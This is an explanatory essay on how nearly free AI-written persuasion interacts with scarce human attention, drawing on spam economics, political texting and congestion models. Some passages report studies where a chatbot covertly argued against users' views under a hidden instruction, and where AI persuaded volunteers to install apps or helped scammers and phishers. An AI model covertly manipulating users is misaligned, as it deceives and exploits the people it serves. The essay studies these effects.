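# Limiting persuasive messages when AI makes them almost free to produce

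## What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

Persuasive messages are written to change what someone else thinks or does. They include campaign texts, charity appeals, advertisements and sales emails, as well as job applications and papers submitted to scientific journals, whose writers also want something from a busy reader. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write all of these for almost no money, but people have no more time to read them than before. Each sender therefore has a reason to send more than receivers would like, and senders as a group can end up worse off too, because their messages crowd one another out.

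### Three costs

Persuading someone takes the sender's money and the receiver's attention. The sender pays a production cost to write or make each message, and a delivery cost, such as the phone carrier's fee, postage or airtime, to get it to each person. The receiver's attention is the seconds or minutes spent reading a message, or just recognising and deleting it.

The cost of producing persuasive messages has fallen sharply. AI developers sell their models' output by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Claude Sonnet models, and smaller models cost far less. At that price, a 50-word text message written for one person costs about a tenth of a cent. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid champion debaters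 £30 an hour to compete against AI systems. The debaters spent about 95 seconds on an average reply of 54 words, so each reply cost about 79 pence before any bonus.

AI has done little to change the cost of delivering a message, which depends on the channel. Email was already almost free. Amazon's bulk email service has for years listed a price of ten cents per thousand messages, or a hundredth of a cent each. Texts cost more. RumbleUp, which sells texting services to campaigns, advertises "just a few cents per message". Advertisements cost more still. KPBS (2024), San Diego's public broadcaster, reported that a television commercial can easily cost six figures, and that mailers or digital ads cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars depending on the district. A model can write the commercial's script and perhaps generate the footage, but the station still charges for the slot.

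AI saves the most on messages that people used to have to write one at a time, such as tailored emails, answers to voters' questions and cover letters. Suppose a campaign wants to text a million voters. If everybody gets the same wording, the writing was never expensive, and delivery at three cents each comes to $30,000 with or without AI. If every voter gets a different message, human writers working at the debaters' speed would need about 26,000 hours, while the model's output would cost about $1,000.

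The receiver's cost has not fallen. If glancing at an unwanted text and deleting it takes five seconds, and the receiver's time is worth $20 an hour (both rough guesses), the text costs the receiver a little under three cents, about what the sender paid to deliver it. The same five seconds spent on an email are worth nearly 300 times what the sender paid to deliver it.

The economist Herbert Simon's 1971 paper, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, made the general point that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon complained that people count the cost of producing and transmitting information but forget the cost of receiving it, and suggested that friends work out the full cost of their daily newspaper, including the value of their reading time. Simon also argued that a new information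 system reduces the demand on everyone's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A machine that writes messages increases that demand, unless people use it to read their incoming messages instead.

Limited attention can create two problems for senders, saturation and fatigue. Saturation occurs when more messages arrive than people are willing to read, so an extra message mostly displaces others. Economists treat this as a form of congestion, like traffic. Fatigue occurs when people respond less to messages, or leave a channel, because of the number they receive. Saturation can leave the total amount of reading unchanged while senders compete for shares of it, whereas fatigue reduces the total. For example, a voter who blocks all political texts after receiving forty won't see any later ones, regardless of their quality or sender.

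### How strong AI persuasion is

In the research, a message is "persuasive" only to the extent that it moves people's average opinion toward the sender's position, whether or not the message is true. Researchers measure this by randomly assigning people to receive either the message or something neutral, asking both groups the same question afterwards, and comparing their average answers.

AI systems are very good by this measure. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the experiments on opinion, the partner argued for a position on a UK policy question, typically for about 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary online workers moved opinion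 by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems, commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinion by about 13 points.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters reached 9.7 points, still about four behind the AI. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

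AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across human and AI persuaders, the shift in opinion correlated very closely with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of *accurate* claims. These are correlations across 13 groups of conversations, so they can't establish why claims help. The experiment on length and pace is stronger evidence that volume matters.

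Six rounds at 294 words each come to nearly 1,800 words, which the reader has to read closely enough to answer. The AI beat the debaters by taking up more of the reader's attention, the one requirement of persuasion that AI has not reduced.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

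Campaigns mostly buy advertisements, which give less room to persuade than a conversation does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI models to standard campaign ads in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the AI models were more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

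### When people can look away

Everyone in those experiments had signed up to take part. Political scientists split persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive the message and then accept it. Participants in a survey experiment are certain to receive the message, so the experiment measures only whether they accept it. Outside a study, people may never receive it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argued for counting both steps when comparing the cost of chatbot persuasion with that of ordinary campaigning.

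Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured what happens without the guarantee. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

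The single open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a finer three-question index, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the covert effect of 0.034.

(The 21 points look much bigger than the 13 that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but most of that is a difference in units. Velez and colleagues counted people who crossed the line into or out of support. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged positions on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved the average answer by 0.49 on a five-point scale, which works out to about 12 points in 100, so the two teams agree rather well.)

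The covert version did so little partly because the argument often never reached people. The chatbot had an opportunity to make it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Five weeks in, just a third of the group had encountered any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested money topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the message, even though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and the service's designers had picked basic income because it touches so many everyday subjects.

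The message's failure to reach some people explains only part of its small effect. Correcting for this roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The people the message did reach mostly got a passing remark, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The covert chatbot may have moved opinion less than the open conversation partly because it was told to be subtle, and subtle arguments may be weak. A side experiment helps separate this from the effect of raising the subject. In the third week, before the main treatment began, the researchers gave some users' chatbots a similar instruction to present social media favourably, then paid participants to discuss social media with them. That moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the covert effect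 on basic income and about half the effect of the open conversation. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that getting people to discuss the subject accounts for a good part of the gap between the covert and open effects, and arguing openly and at length for much of the rest.

A sender also can't simply persuade more aggressively, because even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less inclined to keep using it.

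A campaign's effect is its effect on people who read the message, multiplied by the share of people who read it. Survey experiments hold that share close to one, but in ordinary life it can be tiny. For example, Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, five weeks before a national election, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that across digital content, exposure varies far more from case to case than persuasiveness per exposure does.

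### The 2026 midterms

That national election, the US midterms of November 2026, gives an idea of the scale at which campaigns now compete for the second number. Nobody has an exact count of political texts. Axios' *Why political campaigns won't stop texting you* (2024) used data from the call-blocking company Robokiller to put the total for 2022, the previous midterm year, at 15 billion, or nearly 60 for every American adult. In October 2026, Mesmer's *Political texts are surging in 2026* (2026) put the number in the tens of billions, and on the eve of the election Mesmer's *Political text messages* (2026) described record volumes.

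These figures deserve some suspicion, because 15 billion political texts in 2022 alone is hard to reconcile with the consumer group PIRG's count of automated texts of every kind, which CBS News reports as about 7 billion in 2021 and 19 billion in 2024. The counts probably cover different things, but the upward trend is clear enough. Some people can also receive far more of these texts than others. Political Wire's *The Center of America's Political Spam Text Hell* (2026) quotes the journalist Dhruv Mehrotra, who had received nearly 2,000 fundraising texts meant for someone else.

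Some campaign texts now come from chatbots. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, a virtual assistant texted voters identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate's record. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but whose campaign used chatbots to text voters. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had roughly 50 by July 2026, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human still almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. This makes sense because the first text takes little work to write, and most of the work used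 to be done by the volunteers who answered replies.

Vector Political, another firm in this business, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If those conversations worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, which moved 21 people in a hundred, the firm would have changed about 5,000 minds, or one for every 500 texts. The true number is surely lower, because people who text back about politics tend to be politically engaged, which makes their views the hardest to shift, and because the effect fades. But at a few cents a text, even a low success rate may exceed the break-even response rate, the share of recipients who must respond for a message to pay for itself.

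Advertising is a larger expense. RumbleUp estimates that campaigns spent a record $10.5 billion on ads in the 2024 election cycle, and broadcasters have traditionally received around half of political ad spending in election years, according to S&P Global (2026). Campaigns can now save on filming and editing by making ads with AI, but they still have to pay to reach viewers.

Voters already show signs of fatigue with political texts. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that the texts worked until campaigns overused them. A voter in Cleveland described getting up to five a day and feeling "super, super annoyed".

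### Who can reduce the volume

One response is self-restraint, where senders decide, alone or by agreement, to send fewer messages than would benefit them in the short run. Campaigns, charities and firms can all do this, and AI developers could do something similar by limiting what their models will write in bulk. But a campaign that holds back alone gives its rivals an advantage.

Charging for messages shifts some of the burden from the receiver back to the sender. Whoever runs a channel can charge, so phone carriers, email providers and platforms are the natural candidates, and a legislature could require them to do so. A scientific journal can charge for submissions. In some designs, the receiver sets the price by asking a stranger for a deposit, called an attention bond, and keeps it if the message was unwelcome.

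Filtering sorts messages before the receiver reads them. People can filter messages themselves or have software do it, and governments can set up opt-out lists of people whom senders may not contact. Filtering needs no cooperation from senders, which may be why it is the most developed approach. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that Apple's phones can now move text solicitations out of the main inbox. Phone carriers filter too. Greenwood (2026), in *The Spam Folder Is Coming for Political Texts*, told the campaign industry that it was partly to blame, since the carriers built their spam filters at least in part "because voters hate political calls".

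## The arithmetic of sending to millions

The spam business is a good guide to what senders do when a message costs very little. Spammers could send messages for almost nothing long before AI could write them, and researchers have measured their business unusually well.

### From address to sale

A spammer needs a list of addresses, a way to send, a way past the filters, people who click, and people who pay. In 2008 the Storm botnet handled all of this on a huge scale. A botnet is a network of ordinary people's computers that someone else controls through malicious software. Storm's operators collected email addresses from infected computers' hard drives. Their servers sent each computer a batch of addresses and a template with interchangeable parts, and the computer assembled a slightly different message for every address so that filters couldn't just look for copies.

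Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how well this worked by getting inside the botnet. They ran eight infected machines that relayed orders from the operators' servers to the computers sending the spam. As orders for a pharmacy campaign passed through, the researchers replaced the spammers' web links with links to their own copy of the pharmacy's site. Nobody received extra spam as a result. People who clicked found a convincing shop that returned an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. They excluded visits from automated programs that security companies use to inspect links.

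| Step | Count over 26 days | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The table has no row for messages that reached an inbox, because the researchers couldn't see into other people's accounts. They added test accounts of their own to the lists instead. About 7 in 100,000 messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half would have had to produce a visit. That's hard to believe. Most of the visitors probably had worse filters, and Kanich and colleagues did find a large number of small email domains with no effective protection. (Such domains matter less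 now that a few large providers handle most email.)

The 28 purchases, one for every 12.4 million addresses, came to $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign, if it ran continuously, might have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

The pharmacy campaign's rate rests on only 28 sales, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about one in 9 million to one in 19 million. The researchers also warned strongly against applying their rates to other kinds of spam, and rates varied widely even within their study. Two other Storm campaigns invited people to download a fake electronic postcard, which would normally have infected their computers. The researchers substituted a harmless program, which one person ran for every 265,000 addresses in the first campaign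 and every 178,000 in the second. Both rates were around 50 times the pharmacy's or higher, presumably because the postcard was free.

### The break-even response rate

If *c* is the cost per message and *m* the profit per response, the break-even response rate is

p* = c / m

Paper mail shows how the formula works when messages are expensive. Kanich and colleagues cite estimates that each advertising letter costs 25 cents to a dollar. If a sale brings in $50 of profit, between 0.5% and 2% of recipients have to buy for the sender to break even. The average response to direct mail at the time was about 2%, so a company that mailed everybody in the phone book would soon have lost money.

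The going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages. Online pharmacies paid the people who brought them customers 40% to 50% of each sale, or up to $50 on a $100 order. With a $50 commission, a spammer would break even at one sale per 625,000 messages ($0.00008 divided by $50). The Storm botnet's actual sales rate was about 20 times lower. At the going rate, sending its pharmacy campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 and earned less than $1,400 in commission.

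Storm kept sending anyway, which led Kanich and colleagues to suspect that its operators were advertising their own products and not paying anyone to deliver the messages. Their main cost would have been the wages of two or three good programmers. If so, even spam had a thinner profit margin than its volume suggested, and a modest rise in costs might have hurt its profits.

*The Economics of Spam* (2012), by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, puts the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year. Spammers sent about 100 billion messages a day, according to a 2012 post of the same name on Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper. Dividing the yearly revenue by a year's messages gives about $5.50 per million messages, so the average spammer could afford to spend at most $5.50 to send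 a million. With $100 orders, that revenue amounts to one sale per 18 million messages, which is close to what Storm achieved. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since estimates of spam revenue rest largely on infiltration studies like the Storm one.

Once the botnet is running, an extra million messages cost its owner almost nothing, so p* is close to zero and nearly any address is worth trying. The spammer has no financial reason to leave out people who will never buy.

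### The externality ratio

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, including the time people spent deleting it, the software that filtered out most of it, and the extra computers. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes their finding that email servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam. Dividing the $20 billion by spam's $200 million in revenue gives what Rao and Reiley call the externality ratio, which means that other people lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in.

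The $20 billion covers only the United States, while the $200 million covers the world, so on these figures the worldwide ratio would be even higher.

The economist Joshua Gans thought the costs were much less certain than that. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, he noted that about $14 billion of the total was users' time, an estimate that assumed each unwanted email takes five seconds to deal with and time is worth $25 an hour. When Gans asked around, the answer was closer to one second, which cuts the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. The cost of anti-spam technology, about $6.5 billion, was also a guess, roughly equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. Gans added that some of this money is income for security firms, and that it might simply be the price of an email system in which strangers can write to you.

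Gans still accepted that the ratio was very high, and the calculations support this. With one second per message and the technology figure unchanged, the ratio is about 46. Without the technology costs, it is 14. Using Gans's higher figure for spammers' earnings, $300 million, lowers it further to about 9. So even if the ratio were ten times too high, spam would still cost other people far more than it earned.

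Revenue leaves out what the buyers gained. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is real demand for receiving spam, and 28 people did try to order from the fake pharmacy, which fits that view. But for the gains to match the losses, buyers would have to value their purchases at about 14 times what they paid, even on the lower estimate of $2.8 billion in costs and $200 million in revenue.

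Delivery costs limit how bad the ratio can get. A sender who breaks even earns at least the cost of delivering each message, so the ratio can't be much higher than the value of the receiver's time divided by the delivery cost. If a message takes five seconds to deal with, as assumed earlier, that limit is about one for campaign texts and nearly 300 for bulk email. The limit is lower for campaign texts because their senders have to get much more out of each message to break even, even though the texts may be just as annoying as spam.

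### Putting AI into the formula

When everyone gets the same text, the saving from free writing depends on how many people are on the list. Suppose a writer charges $200 for a message, each sale makes $50, and delivery costs the same as before, a hundredth of a cent for an email and three cents for a text. If AI makes the writing free, the number of sales a sender needs per million messages changes like this:

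| | With a $200 writer | With free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Email to 5,000 people | 802 | 2 |
| Email to a million people | 6 | 2 |
| Text to 5,000 people | 1,400 | 600 |
| Text to a million people | 604 | 600 |

The biggest change is for small emailers. Someone writing to 5,000 people used to need four sales to cover the writer. Now the mailing costs 50 cents, so it is worth sending even with a one in a hundred chance of a single sale. Free writing therefore probably adds more new senders and small campaigns than extra messages from the biggest senders. A text-message campaign still needs 600 sales per million messages to break even, however cheap the writing gets.

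Large spammers have taken up AI too, though it saves them little. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they trained software to recognise AI-written email by treating everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. By April 2025, 51% of the spam was AI-generated. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar, and had not changed their strategies.

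Better wording can still raise a spammer's response rate if more people believe the message or more filters let it through. The 51% is a share, so it doesn't show whether the total amount of spam has risen or fallen.

### When tailoring pays

AI can also write a different message for each person. This raises both the response rate and the cost, so it isn't always worth doing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) compared tailored and generic phishing emails in a test on about 7,700 employees of a German university. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, but these were harmless imitations sent as part of the university's security training. To tailor an email, a program searched the web for the person's address, AI models summarised the results, and another model wrote a suitable message, such as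 an invitation to a conference. Each tailored email cost about three cents. About 10% of people clicked, compared with 3.9% for two generic emails, one written by a human and one by AI. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got 24% of people to click, but wrote to only 100 people.

The comparison between 10% and 3.9% overstates how much tailoring helped. Tailored emails could only go to people with information about them online, and most of the people who got the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent the generic emails to about 600 people who had information online, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Among people with information online, then, tailoring somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

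Suppose that a charity can raise its response rate by 70% this way and that donations rise in proportion to clicks, which the experiment did not test. The charity emails 100,000 past supporters, of whom one in 1,000 would normally give $50. The generic email costs $10 to deliver and raises $5,000. The tailored version costs $3,010 and raises $8,500, so the charity nets $500 more than with the generic one. If it emails 100,000 strangers instead, and only one in 10,000 would normally give, the generic email nets $490 and the tailored one loses $2,160.

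So at three cents each, tailoring favors senders who choose their recipients carefully. Most of that advantage disappears if the sender already has the information and only needs the model to write. At a tenth of a cent per message, the tailored email to strangers makes $740, more than the generic one. But pharmacy spam has such a low response rate that even tripling it would bring in less than a thousandth of a cent more per message, so tailoring at a tenth of a cent would still cost over a hundred times what it earned.

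### The cost of answering replies

For many senders, most of the expense comes after the first message. In the Nigerian email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to spend hours corresponding with everyone who answers, and most of them will drop out before paying.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this to explain why the emails are so absurd. He argued that false positives are a problem for scammers, just as they are for medical tests and spam filters. If a conversation costs *C* and a successful one makes a net gain of *G*, corresponding with everybody is profitable only when the share of people who will eventually send money is above C / (G + C). This is the break-even formula again, with G + C as the profit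 before costs. If only one person in a hundred will pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a conversation. A ridiculous story helps because sceptics don't reply to it.

As an invented example, suppose a believable email gets 10,000 replies and 20 victims, and a ridiculous one gets 500 replies and 10 victims. Each victim loses $2,000, and each conversation costs $20 in labour. The believable email brings in $40,000 but costs $200,000, while the ridiculous one brings in $20,000 and costs $10,000, so only the ridiculous one is profitable. If an AI handles the conversations for ten cents each, the believable email makes $39,000 and the ridiculous one just under $20,000, so the scammer no longer benefits from driving sceptics away.

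Cheaper conversations also lead scammers to bother many more people who were never going to pay. In one of Herley's examples, one person in a hundred is a potential victim, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who. When a success earns nine times the cost of a conversation, the most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of everybody else. If the cost of a conversation falls by a factor of 11, Herley's equations raise those shares to 82% and 18%. The scammer then has 2.4 times as many victims and draws 14 times as many other people into pointless conversations.

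Herley's explanation is elegant, but Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objected that there were no data on which emails succeed. Scammers might be copying one another's old letters without making any such calculation.

There is now better evidence that scammers are choosy because conversations take time and effort. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work there. These operations befriend or romance people by text for weeks before steering them into fake investments. Workers collect a target's age, job and investment experience in the first few conversations, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Their opening messages are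 believable, though, and often look like a text sent to the wrong number. So the interviews support Herley's point that scammers waste effort on people who reply but never pay, but they don't show that scammers use crude wording to avoid such people.

In the compound the researchers mapped in most detail, 87% of the staff worked on the opening messages and the weeks of chat. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI reported using ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies. Some gangs were testing whether one worker could use it to chat with several targets at once. None of the insiders described a scam in which AI ran the whole relationship. They said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. That was in 2024 and 2025, and models have become much cheaper since.

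AI may also be better than people at persuading victims. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the human about four (18%). The sample is tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The gangs' most senior people still handle the last stage of a scam, when the victim hands over money. Taking the money must also cost something, because it requires fake trading sites, money launderers and, for spammers who sell real products, a bank willing to process card payments.

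AI saves less on replies in political texting because campaigns still have to pay to deliver the opening messages. At three cents a text and Vector Political's rate of about one conversation per hundred texts, delivery costs around $3 per conversation. A worker earning $20 an hour who spent ten minutes on each conversation would add another $3.33. An AI that answers for a few cents therefore cuts the cost of a conversation roughly in half.

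## Why senders together use up attention

The break-even response rate is the share of recipients who must respond for a sender to cover its costs. The actual response rate depends partly on who else is writing to the same people, since a person who opens thirty messages a day may leave the rest unread.

The economists Anderson and de Palma modelled this competition for a reader's attention in *Information Congestion* (2008), with junk mail, spam and telemarketing in mind. They noted that nearly half of American bulk mail went unopened to landfill or recycling.

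### A crowded mailbox

Their model has one receiver and many possible senders, each of whom can send her one message. A sender's rank, θ, runs from 0 for the sender who would earn the most if she reads the message to 1 for the sender who would earn the least. The sender at θ earns π(θ) if she reads the message and nothing if she doesn't. Every sender pays the same cost γ to send a message, which covers both production and delivery.

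The share of senders who write is *n*, and the amount the receiver reads, measured on the same scale, is φ. She can't tell which messages are good before she opens them, so she picks at random, and every message has the same chance, φ/*n*. If two thirds of the senders write and she reads a third, for example, that chance is one half. Senders keep joining from the front of the line until the last one only just covers the cost:

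(φ / n) × π(n) = γ

The receiver decides how much to read. A message from sender θ is worth s(θ) to her, but she can't tell messages apart before opening them, so she relies on the average value of everything in the mailbox. Each extra message takes up time she values more than the time she spent on the one before. She stops when the average benefit of a message equals the value of the time needed to read one more. If less useful senders join, the average falls and she reads less.

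When the receiver stops reading before the end of her pile of messages, the channel is saturated, and Anderson and de Palma count four losses. Senders pay for messages nobody reads. The receiver spends time on offers she doesn't want. She also misses some she would have wanted, and the senders of those offers lose the profit.

They compare her attention to a fishery that is open to everyone. Each extra boat catches some fish that the others would have caught, and its crew has no reason to care. A single owner of the fishery would limit the boats, just as the owner of a television channel limits advertisements. If viewers notice only half the advertisements, an advertiser would pay twice as much to be sure of being noticed, so the channel could run half as many for the same revenue. An ordinary inbox has no such owner. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) applies the same idea to social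 media, describing attention as a common good threatened by over-exploitation.

The receiver also adds to the problem, because she ignores the senders' profit when she decides to stop reading. As a result, she reads less than would be best for everyone together.

### What happens as sending gets cheaper

The following example follows the rules of Anderson and de Palma's model, but its numbers are invented. A message that the receiver reads is worth 1 − θ to her and the same to its sender, so the best message is worth 1 to each of them and the worst is worth nothing. Reading φ messages takes her 1.25φ² of effort, measured in the same units, so reading the next one takes 2.5φ.

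If half the senders write, the average message is worth 0.75 to her, so she reads until 2.5φ = 0.75, or φ = 0.30, which is 60% of the messages she received. The last sender to join would earn 0.50 if she read the message, and the chance of that is 60%, so the expected gain from sending is 0.30. Half the senders therefore write when sending costs 0.30. The other rows work the same way.

| Cost of sending | Senders who write | Share of messages she reads | Receiver's surplus | Senders' profit | Total |
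|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 33% | 100% | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.194 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 60% | 0.1125 | 0.075 | 0.1875 |
| 0.06 | 80% | 30% | 0.072 | 0.096 | 0.168 |
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Lowering the cost of sending raises the total at first. At a cost of 0.80, which is higher than any in the table, only a fifth of the senders write. The receiver reads everything and would read more, and the total is 0.15, no better than when sending is free. The total peaks at a cost of about 0.67, where saturation begins, and falls as sending gets cheaper still.

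When the cost of sending a message falls from 0.30 to zero, the number of messages doubles. The receiver reads a third fewer messages and gets less out of each, so her surplus falls by more than half. The senders as a group gain slightly, because they earn 0.125 less from her reading but save 0.15 in sending costs. So senders may not want restraint, even when the extra messages do more harm than good overall.

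Some senders would prefer that sending cost something, though. The sender at the front of the line makes 0.30 when sending costs 0.30 but only 0.20 when it is free, because the chance of being read falls from 60% to 20%. Everyone in the front quarter loses when sending is free, and the gains go to the other three quarters, most of whom couldn't afford to write before.

The group's gain also depends on how strongly the receiver reacts, and senders as a group lose if cheap messages put people off enough. Suppose instead that every message takes some minimum effort to read, so that reading a share φ of them takes effort 0.4φ + 0.5φ². As sending gets cheaper, the senders' combined profit now rises to 0.09 when sending costs 0.20, then drops to 0.05 when sending is free. The receiver reads only a third as much when sending is free as when it costs 0.20.

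The table is also generous in another way, because unread messages cost the receiver nothing. If each one she receives annoys her by 0.05, a twentieth of what the best message is worth, free sending wipes out her entire surplus of 0.05. She might as well leave the channel, and then the senders get nothing. (When people can opt out, Anderson and de Palma find that too many do, because they ignore what senders lose.)

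Some people get far more messages than others for the same reason. A receiver who is worth five times as much to every sender is like one who costs a fifth as much to reach. If sending costs 0.30, half the senders write to an ordinary receiver and 80% write to the more valuable one, who reads a smaller share of the messages. A voter in a close race is roughly like the more valuable receiver.

### Costs and charges

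In the table, the cost of sending represents resources used up, such as a writer's time or a carrier's equipment. A charge is different because somebody receives the money. Anderson and de Palma prove that a small charge in a saturated channel raises the sum of the senders' profit and the revenue from the charge. Their proof assumes that more profitable messages are at least as useful to the receiver as less profitable ones.

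In the example, suppose that sending is actually free and someone imposes a charge of 0.30. The senders are left with 0.075 after paying 0.15 in charges. If they get that money back, they have 0.225, which is more than the 0.10 they had before. If a phone company keeps it, they are worse off. The receiver gains either way. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, by Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, proposes an attention bond, which could let her keep the money too.

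A charge on senders can't fully solve the problem, because the receiver still reads too little. When sending is free, the best possible total in the example is 0.44, with 44% of the senders writing and the receiver reading every message. A charge alone can reach about 0.42, and reaching 0.44 would also require paying the receiver to read. That payment would be hard to run, since she could claim to have read messages she had thrown away.

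### When a higher cost helps every sender

Each sender in that model writes once. Campaigns and advertisers repeat themselves, and Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, let them. The receiver now reads a fixed number of messages, and reading a second one from the same sender has no effect. If *n* is the total number of messages, a sender who writes *m* times reaches her with probability

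1 − (1 − φ/n)^m

Extra messages work like extra lottery tickets, and the senders with the most to gain buy the most.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she reads 100 messages and that each costs $1 to send. Reaching her would earn 48 senders $20 each and another eight $3 each. If the 48 send four messages each and the eight send one each, she gets 200, and each message has a 50% chance of being read. No sender can expect to do better by sending more or fewer messages. The fourth message adds $1.25 to a $20 sender's expected earnings, but a fifth would add only 63 cents, less than it costs to send. After sending costs, the $20 senders make an average of $14.75 each and the $3 senders make 50 cents, even though she had time to read one message from every sender.

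If the cost rises to $2 per message, repeating a message is no longer worthwhile, so everyone sends one and she reads all 56. The $20 senders make $18 and the $3 senders make $1. Together they pay $112 for sending, down from $200, and all of them gain even if nobody refunds the money. Anderson and de Palma prove that the right increase in cost helps almost every active sender whenever the receiver has time for one message from each.

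These senders could also have settled on one message each at the old cost, because no sender needs a second message if she reads every first one. But a $20 sender who cuts back to one message while the others keep sending extra messages drops from $14.75 to $9.

Raising the cost of sending messages doesn't always work. Jinushi's *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion* (2023) found that it can drive out the senders with the least to gain while the biggest ones keep repeating their messages, and that sometimes no fixed price leads to an efficient outcome. Jinushi suggests raising the cost until everybody stops, then lowering it gradually until congestion appears. This would be a strange way to run an email system, but it shows that a channel's history can matter as much as its current price.

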